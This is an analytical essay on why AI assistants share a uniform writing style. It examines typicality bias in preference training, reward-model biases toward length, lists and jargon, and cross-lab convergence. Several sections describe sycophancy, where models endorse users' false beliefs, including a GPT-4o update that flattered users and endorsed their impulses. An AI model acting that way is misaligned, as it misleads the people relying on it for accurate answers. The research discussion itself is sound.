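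Selection by people would probably have a modest effect by itself. Suppose two jokes are equally common among the candidates, but one is more typical, with a likelihood one standard deviation higher. In HelpSteer, that difference multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.42. If a developer draws two candidates at random and keeps the one a rater prefers, the more typical joke's share of the examples rises from 50% to only about 54%. SFT would then teach the model roughly that proportion. The formula for preference optimization, with beta at 0.1, would instead multiply the odds of the model producing the more typical joke by about 33. The effect of selection could be much stronger if developers always kept the answer that a reward model scored highest in a large set, and the examples could also be more uniform if the people writing them used stock phrases.

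Examples from other models are a more serious possibility, because those models may pass on a bias that their own preference training has amplified. The Olmo 3 lineages were trained on such examples. Many of Instruct's came from GPT models that had been through preference training, so if inherited typicality were the main problem, one might expect them to narrow the model further. Instead, average diversity rose. Karouzos and colleagues think the number of sources matters more, since several different teachers cover a wider range of answers than two do. However, they did not vary the number of teachers separately, and retraining a model that has already collapsed may itself affect diversity.

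None of the three 2026 studies measured whether SFT examples are unusually typical. A researcher could test this by using a base model to compare the likelihood of the examples with that of other answers to the same prompts that independent judges consider equally good. If the examples were consistently more likely, the reply would have direct support. If they were narrow but no more likely, the cause would be something else, such as a small group of writers or a company's style guide. A style guide can narrow a model toward text that is improbable under its base model, for example by requiring every joke to end with an offer to tell another.

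## Whether typicality explains the assistant register

An explanation of the assistant register has to cover both why assistants' writing varies so little and why it has this particular style, since a model can repeat itself in any style. If an assistant answered every request for a coffee joke with the same mock-Shakespearean couplet, typicality bias might explain why the couplet never changed, but not why it was mock-Shakespearean.

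Many hallmarks of the assistant register are rare in human writing. This makes it hard to explain the register by saying that raters reward writing they already know, since it is unclear how they became familiar with those hallmarks.

### Rare in human writing, common in machine writing

Character names are the easiest case to count. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories by asking four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI for a story, with no further instructions. Just over half of the stories mention a lighthouse, and 26.5% mention an Elias. The name "Elias" is about 900 times as frequent in the stories as in a collection of 2,700 recent novels. "Elara" appears 1,221 times per million words in the stories, 1.2 times per million in the fiction used to train Olmo 3's base model, and almost never in the novels.

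Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, found similar repetition when 20 models wrote stories around five given objects. In the English stories, 18.0% of the named characters were called Elara, while Jacob, the most common name in the American birth records they used, accounted for 0.7% of births. Only about half of the English-language characters had a first name that appears anywhere in American records from 1880 to 2008. The researchers cite typicality bias as a root cause of such repetition, but they did not test that claim.

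Ordinary vocabulary shows the same pattern. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 to the base and instruction-tuned versions of a small Llama model and had each version continue them. The tuned model used "underscore" as a verb 124.9 times per million words, compared with 4.3 for the base model. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of those were also significantly more frequent in its output than in the real second halves of the abstracts. Tuning evidently moved the model away from human usage, although this comparison can't separate the effects of preference optimization from those of supervised fine-tuning.

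The differences extend to grammar. According to a summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), Reinhart and colleagues had six models continue human texts and compared the results on 66 linguistic features. Instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses ("Elias climbed the stairs, counting each step") two to five times as often as people, and nominalizations ("reliance" for "rely") 1.5 to 2 times as often. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that essays written with a language model had 50% fewer pronouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote themselves. Raters who wanted ordinary prose would not push a model in this direction.

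### How sharpening can make a rare choice dominant

Defenders of the typicality account can reasonably reply that sharpening can produce frequencies that no human text has, because it favors the most likely option even if that option was uncommon to begin with.

Suppose a base model starting a story picks one name 2% of the time and each of 98 other names 1% of the time. With a gamma of 2, the leading name's share rises to about 4%. With a gamma of 5 it reaches 25%, and with 6.7 it passes 50%. Users would see the name constantly, even though no rater had found it common. A story also involves many such choices. If a model always picks the most likely name, job and setting, each choice is unremarkable, but the combination recurs in a way it never would among human writers. Hamilton and Mimno found that 49.1% of their stories combined a stock name, profession and location.

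Phrases that were already common fit this explanation well. "One of the most" is among the most frequent four-word sequences in the larger corpora of *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), which counted it 2,787 times in machine-written text and 870 times in human text. These are raw counts, so the comparison assumes the two corpora are similar in size.

However, sharpening can't change the order of the options. An option that starts out less likely than another ends up even further behind. "Clockmaker" is more frequent than "fisherman" in Hamilton and Mimno's generated stories (108 against 62 per million words), but much less frequent in the fiction from Olmo 3's base training (0.0 against 7.6) and later training (1.4 against 9.3).

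French names only partly support the reply. Leo was the most common name both in the stories and among births, with 16.6% of characters and 0.7% of births, but the rankings differ after that. Gabriel also accounted for 0.7% of births but was not among the top five names in the stories, while Léa accounted for 0.4% of births and 6.6% of characters.

These mismatches weaken the simplest version of the reply but don't refute it. Birth records and word counts are poor substitutes for the probabilities a base model assigns after a request for a story. A clockmaker may be a likely hero for a short fable even if few texts mention one. A researcher could have Olmo 3's base model write thousands of stories and check whether Elias and Elara are already the most common names. Neither study reports such a test.

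The size of gamma is a harder problem. Hamilton and Mimno's stories average 640 words. If we convert the HelpSteer estimate of alpha to whole answers and set beta to 0.1, gamma is only about 1.01 for a 640-token story, so a name that starts at 2% stays at 2%. This is plausible because a rater comparing two long stories has little reason to choose between them based on the hero's name.

The reply is stronger if raters favour a predictable kind of story that also tends to contain these names. Suppose 1% of a base model's stories are stock tales whose text is, token for token, more predictable than the rest by one standard deviation of the gaps in HelpSteer. The same alpha and beta would make these tales about 33 times as frequent relative to the others, raising their share from 1% to about 25%. The name Elias would then become more common because it tends to appear in predictable stories. This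 can be tested, because it implies that lighthouse stories should be more predictable to a base model throughout, even with the names masked.

Another explanation is the training data. In Olmo 3's post-training stories, "Elara" appears 108 times per million words, about 90 times its rate in the earlier fiction, so the model could have learned the name before any sharpening. Hamilton and Mimno found at least one of 11 stock words, including Elias, Elara and lighthouse, in 3.0% of the stories used for SFT, 8.0% of those used for DPO and 10.9% of those for reinforcement learning.

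The higher rate at DPO does not show that raters prefer the stock words, because Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each pair. If the rejected answers contain these words just as often, the comparisons gave no training signal in favour of them. Even if the preferred answers contain them more often, raters' taste may not be the reason. The preferred answers in Olmo 3 often come from a stronger model, which may use these words more.

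Hamilton and Mimno suspect a different cause, though they leave it for future work. Many of the post-training stories involve copyrighted characters or adult content, and alignment may teach the model to avoid both, leaving harmless tales about lighthouse keepers. If this explanation is right, alignment favored these tales because they were safe rather than familiar.

Sharpening could explain the excess of participial clauses only if they compete with many rarer alternatives, and nobody appears to have measured whether they do. Suppose people use a participial clause in 10% of the places where one would fit, and a single alternative in the other 90%. A gamma of 2 would cut the clause's share to about 1%. If the other 90% were instead split among 18 constructions at 5% each, the same gamma would raise the clause's share to 18%.

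### Length, lists and learned words

Sharpening explains the length of assistants' answers much less well. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compared reviews of scientific papers and found that the average length for each of 12 language models ranged from 194 to 516 words, compared with 155 for human reviewers. Typicality doesn't explain the difference, because it favours short answers when measured on the whole text and neither long nor short ones when measured per token.

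Raters and reward models may have other biases that favour length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five traits: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattery. For each trait, they took answers to 100 questions and used GPT-4o to increase the trait while changing as little else as possible. They then rewrote the result to remove the trait, so that both answers in each pair were rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models and three AI judges.

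The reward models chose the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. Their preference for lists matched people's, so with lists, training probably gives raters what they want, at least within a single answer. But for both jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs.

This complicates the second premise, that rewards reflect the raters' preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source in 2,500 examples from Skywork, the collection used to train all four reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time; for lists, the figure was 65.5%. They suggest that reward models turn such slight imbalances into strong preferences. Across the five traits, having more of the trait correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and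 −0.12 with people's. Part of the register may therefore come from what reward models learned by mistake. However, the people who judged the rewritten pairs were not the source of the Skywork ratings, so some of the gap may be a difference between two groups of judges.

Juzek and Ward tested more directly whether people prefer learned-sounding words. They had the tuned Llama model write many versions of each abstract, discarded those with notorious words such as "realm", and paired the version containing the most overused words with the one containing the fewest. The paired versions were nearly the same length. The researchers recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to resemble the workforce that rates answers for AI companies. After they excluded careless participants, 4,039 ratings of 30 pairs remained, and 52.4% favoured the version with more overused words.

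The evidence for even this slight preference is weaker than the paper suggests. Its main test gives a significant result but treats all the ratings as independent. A second analysis allows for differences among raters and abstracts, but it tests whether the average differs from zero, not from the relevant value of 50%. The published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 50% is within the margin of error.

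If the preference is real, it also points away from typicality, because the base model used these words *less* often, so raters who favour them are favouring less typical vocabulary. Juzek and Ward suggest that people skimming unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality. This may not hold for every word. When the word-rich version contained "nuanced", raters chose it only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. They may have come to associate the word with chatbots, although Juzek and Ward noticed the pattern only afterwards and call for more data.

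None of these experiments measured likelihood, so they can't show how separate each bias is from typicality. The table gives a judgment for each trait.

| Trait | Likely effect on average likelihood per token | Separable from typicality? |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Raises it if the extra words are predictable filler, lowers it if they add detail | Yes, by comparing long and short answers that are equally predictable |
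| Lists | Unclear | Probably; a list can be easier to scan whatever its wording |
| Jargon | Lowers it in most contexts | Yes; the two biases pull in opposite directions |
| Vagueness | Raises it, because general statements are easy to predict | Hardly, in the existing pairs |
| Flattery | Depends on what the user has said | Partly |

Bharadwaj and colleagues have published their data, so a researcher could compute the likelihood of both versions in each pair and see how far likelihood accounts for each preference. Vagueness deserves the most attention, because a preference for answers that make many safe, general claims would look just like typicality bias in a regression on likelihood and would produce much of the blandness that people complain about in chatbots.

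### Agreement and flattery

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is wrong, has the most developed theory of these biases. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the same end-point formula as Zhang and colleagues, but ask about a type of answer instead of a single one. They divide the possible answers to a mistaken user into those that agree and those that correct the mistake. Their result implies:

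new odds of agreeing = old odds × (average of exp(score / beta) among agreeing answers / average of exp(score / beta) among correcting answers)

Suppose the starting model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and raters prefer agreeing answers 55% of the time, which would score every agreeing answer 0.2 points higher than every correcting one. Training then raises agreement to 23% with beta at 1, and to 65% with beta at 0.1. If the starting model almost never agrees, because it assigns the false claim a very low probability, training has little agreement to amplify.

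The formula averages exponentials, so very high scores count for more as beta shrinks. A few agreeing answers with very high scores can make a model more sycophantic even if agreeing answers score lower on average.

Shapira and colleagues also trace the score gap to the raters. With weak optimization, whether training increases sycophancy depends on the average log-odds of agreeing answers beating correcting ones, which isn't the same as how often they win. For example, if agreement wins 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 5% in the tenth, the average log-odds are negative, and training would make the model less sycophantic. A mild bias toward agreement can therefore be harmless if raters strongly reject agreement in the worst cases.

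Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. They then sampled several answers from a fine-tuned model and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others. They had measured the score gap between agreeing and correcting answers on a different model's output, so this was a fair test of whether the gap predicts the change in sycophancy.

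The experiment supports the theory of amplification better than the claim about raters. It measured the scores of finished reward models, which could score agreement higher for reasons unrelated to human taste, and on most prompts they scored correction higher. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs, people chose the flattering version only about half the time, while AI judges chose it about 75 to 85% of the time. Those pairs concern excessive agreement and praise more than factual errors, but they give little evidence that people generally prefer flattery.

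The choice of raters may matter. The people in that study were judging replies to someone else's question, and flattery is easier to notice when it is aimed at another person. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts produces more sycophancy than training on independent ratings, because a person who holds a mistaken belief tends to prefer the answer that shares it. This difference would not follow from typicality bias, since a stock phrase should be about as familiar to either kind of rater.

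Another way to separate the two biases is to keep both answers fixed and reverse the user's opinion. If a rater prefers "Yes, modern art is lazy" when the user dislikes modern art and the opposite answer when the user loves it, familiar wording can't be the reason. Base-model likelihood is less reliable here, because text that begins with an opinion often goes on to agree with it, so the agreeing answer may be more likely in both cases. A regression like the one on HelpSteer could then count sycophancy as typicality.

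### Whether familiarity is changing

The register may be becoming less unusual as people use language models to edit their writing. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues had three models polish Reddit stories and computer science abstracts that people wrote before ChatGPT. The models mostly preserved the meaning, but the texts became more alike in complexity, with the variance falling by 21 to 50% across datasets and models.

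Sourati and colleagues also examined nearly 780,000 real texts from 2018 onward and found that variation in complexity declined after ChatGPT's release in stories, local news and abstracts. This evidence is less conclusive, partly because the decline in abstracts began before the release and then steepened. Estimated AI use predicted later declines in stories and abstracts but not in news, and the test for stories used 20 months of past values from a series only 83 months long.

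People who read more machine-edited text may grow used to its wording and start to prefer it, so new ratings would push the next models further in the same direction. This hypothesis is plausible, but Sourati and colleagues did not study raters. Text can become less varied without moving toward the assistant register, but other evidence suggests that edited text does pick up some of its traits. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports that even when people asked for minimal edits, models increased the use of adjectives by 40 to 87% and cut pronouns by 31 to 56%.

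This loop could help maintain the register, but it can't explain how the register began, because early chatbots already had it when people had read very little machine-written text. The loop could also weaken the register if raters tire of the style, as the result for "nuanced" suggests they might.

A developer that kept its comparisons from 2022 could test the hypothesis by having new raters judge the same pairs. If familiarity has shifted, the new raters should choose the answer with more of the register's features more often than the original raters did. The developer would need to recruit similar people and give them the same instructions, and even then other tastes may have changed since. Comparing raters who read a lot of machine-written text with raters who read little would avoid the gap in time, but people who dislike the style may also avoid reading it. An experiment like the one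 suggested earlier for jokes would deal with both problems by randomly assigning people to read either edited or unedited versions of the same articles before rating any answers.

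## Whether developers with different goals end up alike

The biases described so far could give one model a recognizable style. Typicality bias would give every company's assistant the *same* style only if it pulled all of them in the same direction (premise 4) and the character each company wants had too little influence to change that direction (premise 5).

### Why a shared bias need not give a shared result

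As Zhang and colleagues model it, typicality bias pushes each assistant toward the responses that its own base model already makes most probable. If those responses differ between companies, a bias the companies all share can even make their assistants less alike.

Suppose one company's base model tells four equally funny coffee jokes, the mugging joke 40% of the time, the cold-brew joke 30%, and the other two 20% and 10%. A rival's base model has the same rates, except that the mugging and cold-brew jokes are swapped. Two answers from the same base model match 30% of the time, and two answers from different base models match 29% of the time. With a gamma of 6.7, matches within a model rise to 77%, but matches between the models fall to 22% because each assistant now mostly repeats a different joke. With a gamma of only 1.29, matches between the models rise slightly, to 31%, because both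 tell the same two least common jokes less often.

If both base models had started with the same favourite and the same proportions, matches between them would also have reached 77%.

Raters could also make assistants converge, because they might find much the same things familiar whichever company hires them. Suppose all raters find each joke familiar in proportion to how often the first model tells it. With the same alpha and beta as before, the rival's assistant then switches to the mugging joke and tells it 79% of the time, and the two assistants tell the same joke 71% of the time. Assistants could then converge even if their base models differed, provided that raters everywhere shared a strong enough taste.

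### Favourite words

The most direct evidence on whether models share favourite answers comes from one-word replies. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave 105 models from more than 20 labs 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", usually eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers about trees, and "hammer" 95% of those about tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, one word took at least 80% of all answers. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

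Models that avoid the most common answer tend to agree on the next one. When they named an inventor other than Edison, they named Tesla 95% of the time. The one-word limit doesn't seem to cause this agreement, since "oak" still came first in 95% of replies when Parikh removed the limit.

Several open models have published checkpoints from before any assistant training, so Parikh could look for these favourites there. For each category, Parikh took about six of the panel's most common answers and checked which one each base model gave the highest probability. It was the panel's top answer in 56 to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. This is good evidence that base models share favourites, at least in categories where the culture has an obvious example.

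The timing of the convergence fits typicality bias less well, because most of it happened during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before the models were trained on preference comparisons with DPO. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B gave the panel's top answer 23% of the time, which rose to 54% after SFT and 58% after DPO. In Tulu 3 8B, the rate rose from 5% to 22% after SFT, then fell to 19% after DPO. Part of the increase at SFT is just the models learning to answer the question, but preference comparisons added little in OLMo and nothing in Tulu.

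"Serendipity" is even harder to explain as a base-model favourite that later training sharpened. The OLMo 3.1 32B base model never produced it in 199 attempts. After SFT it was the top answer, at 14%, and the later stages reduced it to 7% and then 2%. Parikh found the word in 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples. In the examples that teach tool use, an imaginary random-word tool returned it more often than any other word. That link is only a correlation, but it illustrates another way different developers' models could end up alike. If developers train on similar machine-written examples, their models can acquire a favourite that none of the base models had.

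Parikh compared models' answers with published records of the first example people give for a category. If the models' answers resulted from raters preferring what is familiar, one might expect models and people to have the same favourites. In the 14 categories with full data, counting one vote per model, they shared a top answer in only five. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of people, but models gave it 3 times in 828 answers. The people were American undergraduates around 2004, and the first word that comes to mind need not be the one a person would prefer to read. Still, the comparison gives little support to the idea that the models' answers result from a common human taste.

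It is clearer that the models' answers cluster than why they do. Across 20 categories, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's.

### Longer answers

Assistants that agree about trees may still write differently. The best-known study of longer answers is *Artificial Hivemind* by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), which tested more than 70 models and reported on 25 in detail. The researchers chose 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, such as for a motto or a product description, and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They used an embedding model to compare the answers.

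The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.82 with one of Alibaba's Qwen models. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two models also gave exactly the same motto, but both were Qwen models, so that match is not evidence of convergence between companies.

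Jiang and colleagues say the cause remains unclear because companies keep their training details private. They mention shared data sources and contamination from machine-written text as possible causes, and leave it to others to separate the effects of the original training data from those of alignment. The study therefore supports the conclusion of premise 4, that models repeat the same things, but doesn't support typicality bias as the reason.

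Even the amount of similarity is disputed, because answers to the same request have a lot in common whoever writes them. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used answers from 43 of the original models to measure the similarity between pairs of answers that express different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, at the bottom of the range that Jiang and colleagues reported for different models. Between 20 and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, the level that the original study treated as a sign of convergence.

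Some of the effect remained, since pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the convergence is real but smaller than it first appeared, and that measuring how much of it is peculiar to machines would require human answers to the same prompts. They tried to collect some, but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions.

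In the same study, Schaeffer and colleagues also found evidence of shared favourites that doesn't depend on embeddings. They asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers used a river. Jiang and colleagues had described metaphors about time as falling into two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers, but in the data from the original 43 models, 90.2% of answers used a river and only 3.3% involved weaving. The description was wrong mostly because the river was so dominant. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it is an extreme case. The river is also an ancient human metaphor for time, and people might choose it nearly as often.

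Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people judge each of 500 pairs of answers, and the judges often disagreed about which was better. Individual raters therefore probably don't all share the same taste. Large groups of raters could still have the same average preferences, which are what matter for a reward model. Testing that would require comparing the ratings that different companies collect for the same answers.

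### Similar content in different forms

An embedding score is a poor measure of register because it mostly reflects subject and meaning. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a human study in which embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with people's judgments of whether two answers meant the same thing. Its correlation with their judgments of form was 0.14, which was not statistically significant.

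Qiu and colleagues therefore measured 25 properties separately in answers from 18 models, using 279 open-ended prompts and at least 30 answers per model to each. They first removed instructions about style from the prompts. For every property, they calculated the average distance between two answers by the same model, between answers by different models, and between random pairs of answers, which usually came from different prompts. They combined these in a score:

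*N* = (random distance − distance between models) / (random distance − distance within a model)

A score of 1 means two models' answers differ no more than two answers from one model, and a score of 0 means they differ as much as random pairs.

| Property | Within a model | Between models | Random pairs | *N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embeddings) | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
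| Sentence-by-sentence content | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Shared word sequences | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Use of headers | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Opening phrases | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |
| Closing phrases | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words. The *N* scores exaggerate this contrast, because random pairs differ more in some properties than in others. A new prompt completely changes the meaning of an answer, so any two answers to the same prompt look close in meaning by comparison. But a new prompt may hardly change how a model opens its answers. The openings in random pairs then differ about as much as those of any two models, which gives a score near 0 even if the models differ only slightly. The researchers acknowledge part of this problem and treat *N* only as a rough ranking.

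The distances support a more modest version of the conclusion. Opening phrases differed nearly five times as much between models as within one model, and closing phrases three times as much. Sentence-by-sentence content differed only about 1.2 times as much. Models were also fairly close to one another in grammar and emotional tone.

In these results, the assistants largely share a tone and grammar, while their headers, greetings and sign-offs depend on the model. The study includes no human answers, so we can't tell from it how unusual the shared tone and grammar are. Assistants could still be easy to recognize as a group despite their differences.

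Software can usually tell which assistant wrote an answer. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five assistants: ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It correctly identified the source of new answers 97.1% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

High accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the assistants differ much, because a classifier could recognize one that always began with "Certainly!" from that word alone. The first token was enough for about 50% accuracy. But Sun and colleagues also tested four smaller assistants and found that accuracy stayed above 90% when they asked for short answers or for plain text without lists and bold type, and when another model had paraphrased or translated the answers. The differences are therefore not limited to a few stock openings.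 The researchers describe ChatGPT as favouring detailed explanations and Claude as more concise.

The same method does not settle whether post-training makes models more distinctive. The classifier was right 96.3% of the time for the four smaller assistants and 87.3% for their base versions. Post-training may have pushed the assistants apart, but they answered chat prompts while the base models continued web pages, and one kind of text may be easier to classify.

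Qiu and colleagues made a better comparison by following Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 through the same stages. The distance in overall meaning between the two fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO. Sentence-by-sentence content and wording also became more alike, but openings, closings and use of headers, which are a large part of what people mean by style, became less alike by the end of training. The fall in overall distance is the best evidence for premise 4, because preference optimization brought two models with different base models closer together. But the Allen Institute for AI made both, so similar preference data or shared methods could explain the result as easily as a universal human taste could.

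### Whether assistants are growing more alike

If a common pull acts on every developer, their models might grow more alike over successive releases. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. They used the requests from the Hivemind study and a psychological test that asks for unusual uses of common objects. The embedding distance between providers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the test, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the requests.

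The trend was negative in all 1,000 repetitions of the analysis, each with a different selection of models. But Patel and colleagues collected only one answer to each prompt from each model and used a single embedding model. In the test of unusual uses, they also compared whole lists, so similar formatting could account for some of the fall.

With more detailed measures, Qiu and colleagues found a mixed trend among 15 open-weight models from five developers, one per developer for each year from 2024 to 2026. The distance between models in overall meaning again fell, by 10%, and differences in their use of lists fell by 40%. But differences grew by almost 10% in sentence-by-sentence content, 85% in opening phrases and 169% in closing phrases. Differences between models changed significantly on 21 properties, and grew on 14 of them.

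Over the same period, each model's answers became more similar to one another on 17 of the 22 properties that changed. This is the same pattern as in the coffee-joke example, where each assistant settles on its own joke. This doesn't prove that sharpening caused the change, because the models also changed in size and design from year to year.

Not every measure of variety within a model has declined. In *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 differently worded requests for each topic. They broke the answers into about 70 million separate claims and grouped those that meant the same thing. In three of the four model families, newer models tended to make a wider range of claims. GPT-5 was the most varied model, with the equivalent of 2,621 equally common claims per topic, but the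 first 40 pages of a web search were more varied still, at 3,110.

The findings may conflict less than they seem. Qiu and colleagues repeated the same prompt, while Wright and colleagues varied the wording. A newer model could vary its answers more from one request to another while giving more uniform answers to any single request.

Wright and colleagues also found that the most varied models from different families made quite different sets of claims, and they suggest that a user could learn more by asking several models. Parikh reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the one-word answers, describing three assistants as three samples from almost the same distribution. Much of this disagreement comes from the difference in tasks. Models asked to name one tree tend to give the most obvious one, while an essay on democracy can include many different facts.

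Developers may make some of the same changes because they follow industry trends. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) compares 13 models from 2024 and 2026 and reports that answer length depended largely on the year, while references to being an AI depended more on the individual model. Competition or imitation could lead every company to shift toward long answers, and typicality bias gives no particular reason to expect that shift.

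### How strong a design goal must be

Premise 5 concerns a developer who wants something other than the default. If we add that goal to the reward, we can use the end-point formula to work out how strongly the developer must want it.

Suppose a company wants dry jokes, but its base model produces a certain chirpy joke four times as often as an equally funny dry one. Raters follow instructions to prefer dryness, which adds an amount called *goal* to the dry joke's score. After training:

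ratio of dry to chirpy = (1/4)^gamma × exp(goal / beta)

The dry joke becomes as common as the chirpy one when *goal* equals beta × gamma × log(4). The Bradley-Terry model converts that score into the share of comparisons that the dry joke would win if raters cared only about the goal. The table gives the results for a beta of 0.1.

| Strength of typicality bias | Share of wins to become equally common | Share of wins to become nine times as common |
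|---|---|---|
| None (gamma = 1) | 53% | 59% |
| Alpha per token, 20-token jokes (gamma = 1.29) | 54% | 60% |
| Alpha applied to the whole answer (gamma = 6.7) | 72% | 76% |

If the conversion to per-token units is right, typicality bias is a very small obstacle, adding only about one percentage point to what a developer's goal already requires. In the extreme case it adds about 18 points, which raises the requirement to 72%. Trained raters with clear instructions should still be able to meet that, because they can easily tell a dry joke from a cheerful one.

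These figures describe the goal's effect before the raters' preference for the familiar reduces it. The ratings a company collects already include that bias. In those ratings, the dry joke needs to win only about 53% of the time in all three cases to become equally common, so the company can check whether its instructions are strong enough without knowing alpha.

The KL penalty can be a greater obstacle than typicality bias. With beta at 1, the dry joke must win 80% of comparisons even if raters have no typicality bias, because the penalty keeps the model close to its starting behavior. Typicality bias raises the required share to 81% for jokes of 20 tokens. A developer who starts from an SFT model that already tells dry jokes would avoid most of this difficulty.

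So premise 5 is false in its general form, since a goal that raters apply consistently should override typicality. But a goal covers only the traits the developer thought to include, and typicality can still decide between responses that the goal ranks equally. Two companies' models may well make the same choice on traits that neither company's goal covers.

Parikh's results for persona-tuned models, which developers or hobbyists have trained to be less like a standard assistant, fit this prediction. The study scored models by how unexpected their answers were given the other models' answers, and each extra bit means the answers were half as likely. Six persona- and community-tuned models averaged 2.50 bits, compared with 1.54 for models from the leading American labs. But most of the difference disappeared when Parikh turned off random sampling. One of the six, WizardLM-2, fell from 3.04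 bits to 0.94, the lowest score of all. Its most likely answers were the usual ones, and its higher score came from sampling more widely around them.

### Goals in practice

Anthropic added character training with Claude 3, according to its June 2024 post *Claude's Character*. Researchers wrote down traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Claude generated messages relevant to a trait, wrote several answers to each, and ranked the answers by how well they fit the character. Anthropic then trained a preference model on the rankings. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 describes the intended character at much greater length, and the company says Claude uses it to produce training examples and rank possible answers.

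With this method, a model ranks the answers instead of a person, so people's preference for familiar text can influence the result only indirectly, through what the model learned earlier.

Outside the large companies, *Open Character Training*, a 2025 paper by Maiya and colleagues, used a similar method to train 11 personas, including a humorous one and a malevolent one, into three open-weight models. These personas were harder to dislodge with adversarial prompts than ones created by a system prompt, and the models lost little general ability. This is direct evidence that a developer can move a model far from the usual assistant, but not that commercial developers want to. Most of them want an assistant that is helpful, clear and friendly, and similar goals would make assistants similar even without any bias in the ratings.

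Training after the base model can also change a model's answers a lot when nobody is aiming for a character. Two versions of DeepSeek's V3 model, which share an original base, had different top answers in 40 of Parikh's 96 categories. Claude Fable 5's answers were gouda for cheese and mango for fruit in all eight attempts, and its answers overall were less conventional than those of Claude Sonnet 5, which is from the same company and generation. Parikh can't explain the difference, but a company-wide character is unlikely to be the reason.

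How intensively a model is trained may also matter. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), which compares 23 models in several languages, reports that the OLMo-2 and Mistral families gave consistently varied answers, and speculates that their developers steered them less heavily. It also warns that some very small models seem varied only because their output in other languages breaks down.

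A written goal affects a model only once it is part of the training. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, already said they should not be sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses so readily that OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

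The episode shows how premise 5 could come true, but it isn't evidence for typicality bias, because flattery is a different bias. In terms of the formula, the stated goal stayed the same, but its share of the reward shrank and a preference in the ratings came to dominate. OpenAI's user tests had looked favourable, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

OpenAI has since let users choose among preset personalities. The first four, Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, arrived with GPT-5 in August 2025. The same product can write in other styles, which suggests that the familiar one is partly a choice of default.

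Public leaderboards may be the closest thing developers have to a shared pool of raters. On Chatbot Arena, visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site uses a Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into a ranking. Developers who want a high rank have to please the same voters, whatever character they want their models to have.

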